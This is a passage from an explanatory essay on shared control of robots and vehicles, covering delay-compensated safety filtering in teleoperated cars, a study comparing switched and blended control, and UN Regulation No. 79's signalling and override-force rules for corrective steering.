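Delay makes even the size of an override hard to define. In *Shared Control of Teleoperated Vehicles with Delay-Compensated Safety Filtering*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe a car that a remote driver steers over a slow connection. Software in the car uses the commands that have arrived to estimate what the driver is commanding now, and a barrier filter then makes the smallest change to that estimate that keeps the car safe. Suppose the driver has begun to straighten the wheel, but the car has received only the earlier command to turn left. The size of the override a display shows would depend on whether it compares the executed steering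 with the old command, the estimate, or the current position of the driver's hands.

Their system also alerts the remote driver to take over when it predicts danger, with a mathematical limit on how often it misses a danger. If the designers set the tolerance for misses at 5 percent and calibrate the alert on 99 recorded dangers, it should sound in at least 94 percent of dangerous situations. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, since an alert that sounded constantly would satisfy it. As with the F-16 system, people may switch off or ignore a warning that is usually wrong, so a designer has to control false alarms as well as misses.

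### Taking turns, or choosing the weight

A more drastic answer is to switch control between the operator and the robot instead of mixing their commands. The operator then has no blending weight to estimate, and an investigator can tell from the log who was steering. In *Sharing but Not Caring*, participants who preferred switching often said it was simpler and gave them more control.

That study compared the two approaches in two experiments, each with a final sample of 20 people. Participants wore headsets and guided a simulated telepresence robot through a forest, avoiding pools of toxic waste that the robot could not detect. A one-second delay imitated a slow network. In the shared version, participants could use the stick to shift the robot's planned path up to 5 metres to one side. In the second experiment, they also had to spot animals along the way, to test whether shared control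 freed their attention.

There was no detectable difference between the two versions. Workload averaged 48.5 out of 100 with shared control and 50.9 with switching in the first experiment, and 50.6 and 50.3 in the second. Sense of control, completion time and exposure to the waste did not differ significantly either, and participants were almost evenly split on which version they preferred. Most of the Bayes factors were near 0.2, which means that, under the test's assumptions, the data were about five times as likely if the versions were equivalent as if they differed.

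The result weakens the argument that people need to take turns with a robot to feel in control of it. It is less relevant to blending, because the software never mixed the person's steering with its own, and users of the shared version could see the planned path, so they knew what the robot was about to do and what their input had changed. In an earlier design by the same researchers, the robot overrode people's input as soon as they stopped steering, and people complained of "fighting against the robot". The new design made users' adjustments last longer.

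Designers can also keep the blend and give operators authority over how much weight the robot's input gets. But most of Collier's participants did not adjust the dial while steering. Letting people choose a setting before they start, as the wheelchair user who asked for milder help did, seems more practical than having them adjust it during a reach.

### What cars have to signal

Carmakers must tell drivers about some kinds of help. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which sets conditions for approving the steering of road vehicles, defines a corrective steering function as one that changes the wheel angle for a limited time to counter a sudden sideways force, stabilise the vehicle or keep it in its lane.

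In the version that took effect in October 2018, every such correction must immediately turn on a light that stays on for at least one second or as long as the correction lasts, whichever is longer. If the car's stability control makes the correction, that system's flashing lamp can serve instead.

Lane corrections need a sound as well as the light if they last more than 10 seconds in a car or van, or 30 seconds in a bus or lorry. The second correction within three minutes also needs a sound if the driver does not steer during the corrections. From the third correction on, each warning must last at least 10 seconds longer than the one before. The light informs drivers who are still steering, and the sounds seem designed for those who have stopped.

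The regulation also requires that the driver be able to overpower a correction with no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of 5 kilograms. Systems that swerve to avoid a collision have the same limit. They must also alert the driver no later than the start of the swerve, with a light and either a sound or a signal the driver can feel.

These rules have changed since 2018. In early 2019, a UN working party adopted clarifications to the signals for corrective and emergency steering, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The working party was still amending other parts of the regulation in September 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R79*, 2026).

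The regulation treats power steering differently. Power steering adds force to the driver's own turn of the wheel, and the regulation requires warnings for faults but not for normal operation. A similar distinction separates a tremor filter from a robot that pulls toward a predicted goal. Software should give a signal when it changes where the machine goes, but it can reasonably work without one when it strengthens or steadies what a person is doing.

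Under the regulation, a driver using remote-controlled parking stands near the car and has to keep pressing a control throughout the manoeuvre, but cannot steer with it. The driver controls only whether the car moves, while the software controls where it goes. This is much like the Collier system at a weight of 1, except that drivers have no reason to think they are steering.

The regulation covers only road vehicles and their trailers, so it does not bind the maker of a robot arm. The 2018 version would probably also not cover a remotely driven car, since it excludes systems that steer in response to signals sent from outside the vehicle. Brooks and Szafir, Belsare and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues cite no robot standard that requires a signal for each correction. This is weak evidence that no such standard exists, although researchers who study this kind of feedback would have had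 good reason to mention one.

The car rule would need changes to work well for robots. The one-second minimum makes a very short correction visible, which suits a system that rarely acts. But if a safety filter trimmed an arm's motion for a twentieth of a second once every second, the light would stay on continuously, although the filter was active only 5 percent of the time. Operators would soon ignore it, so a rule for robot arms would also need a minimum size of correction, below which the software could act without a signal.
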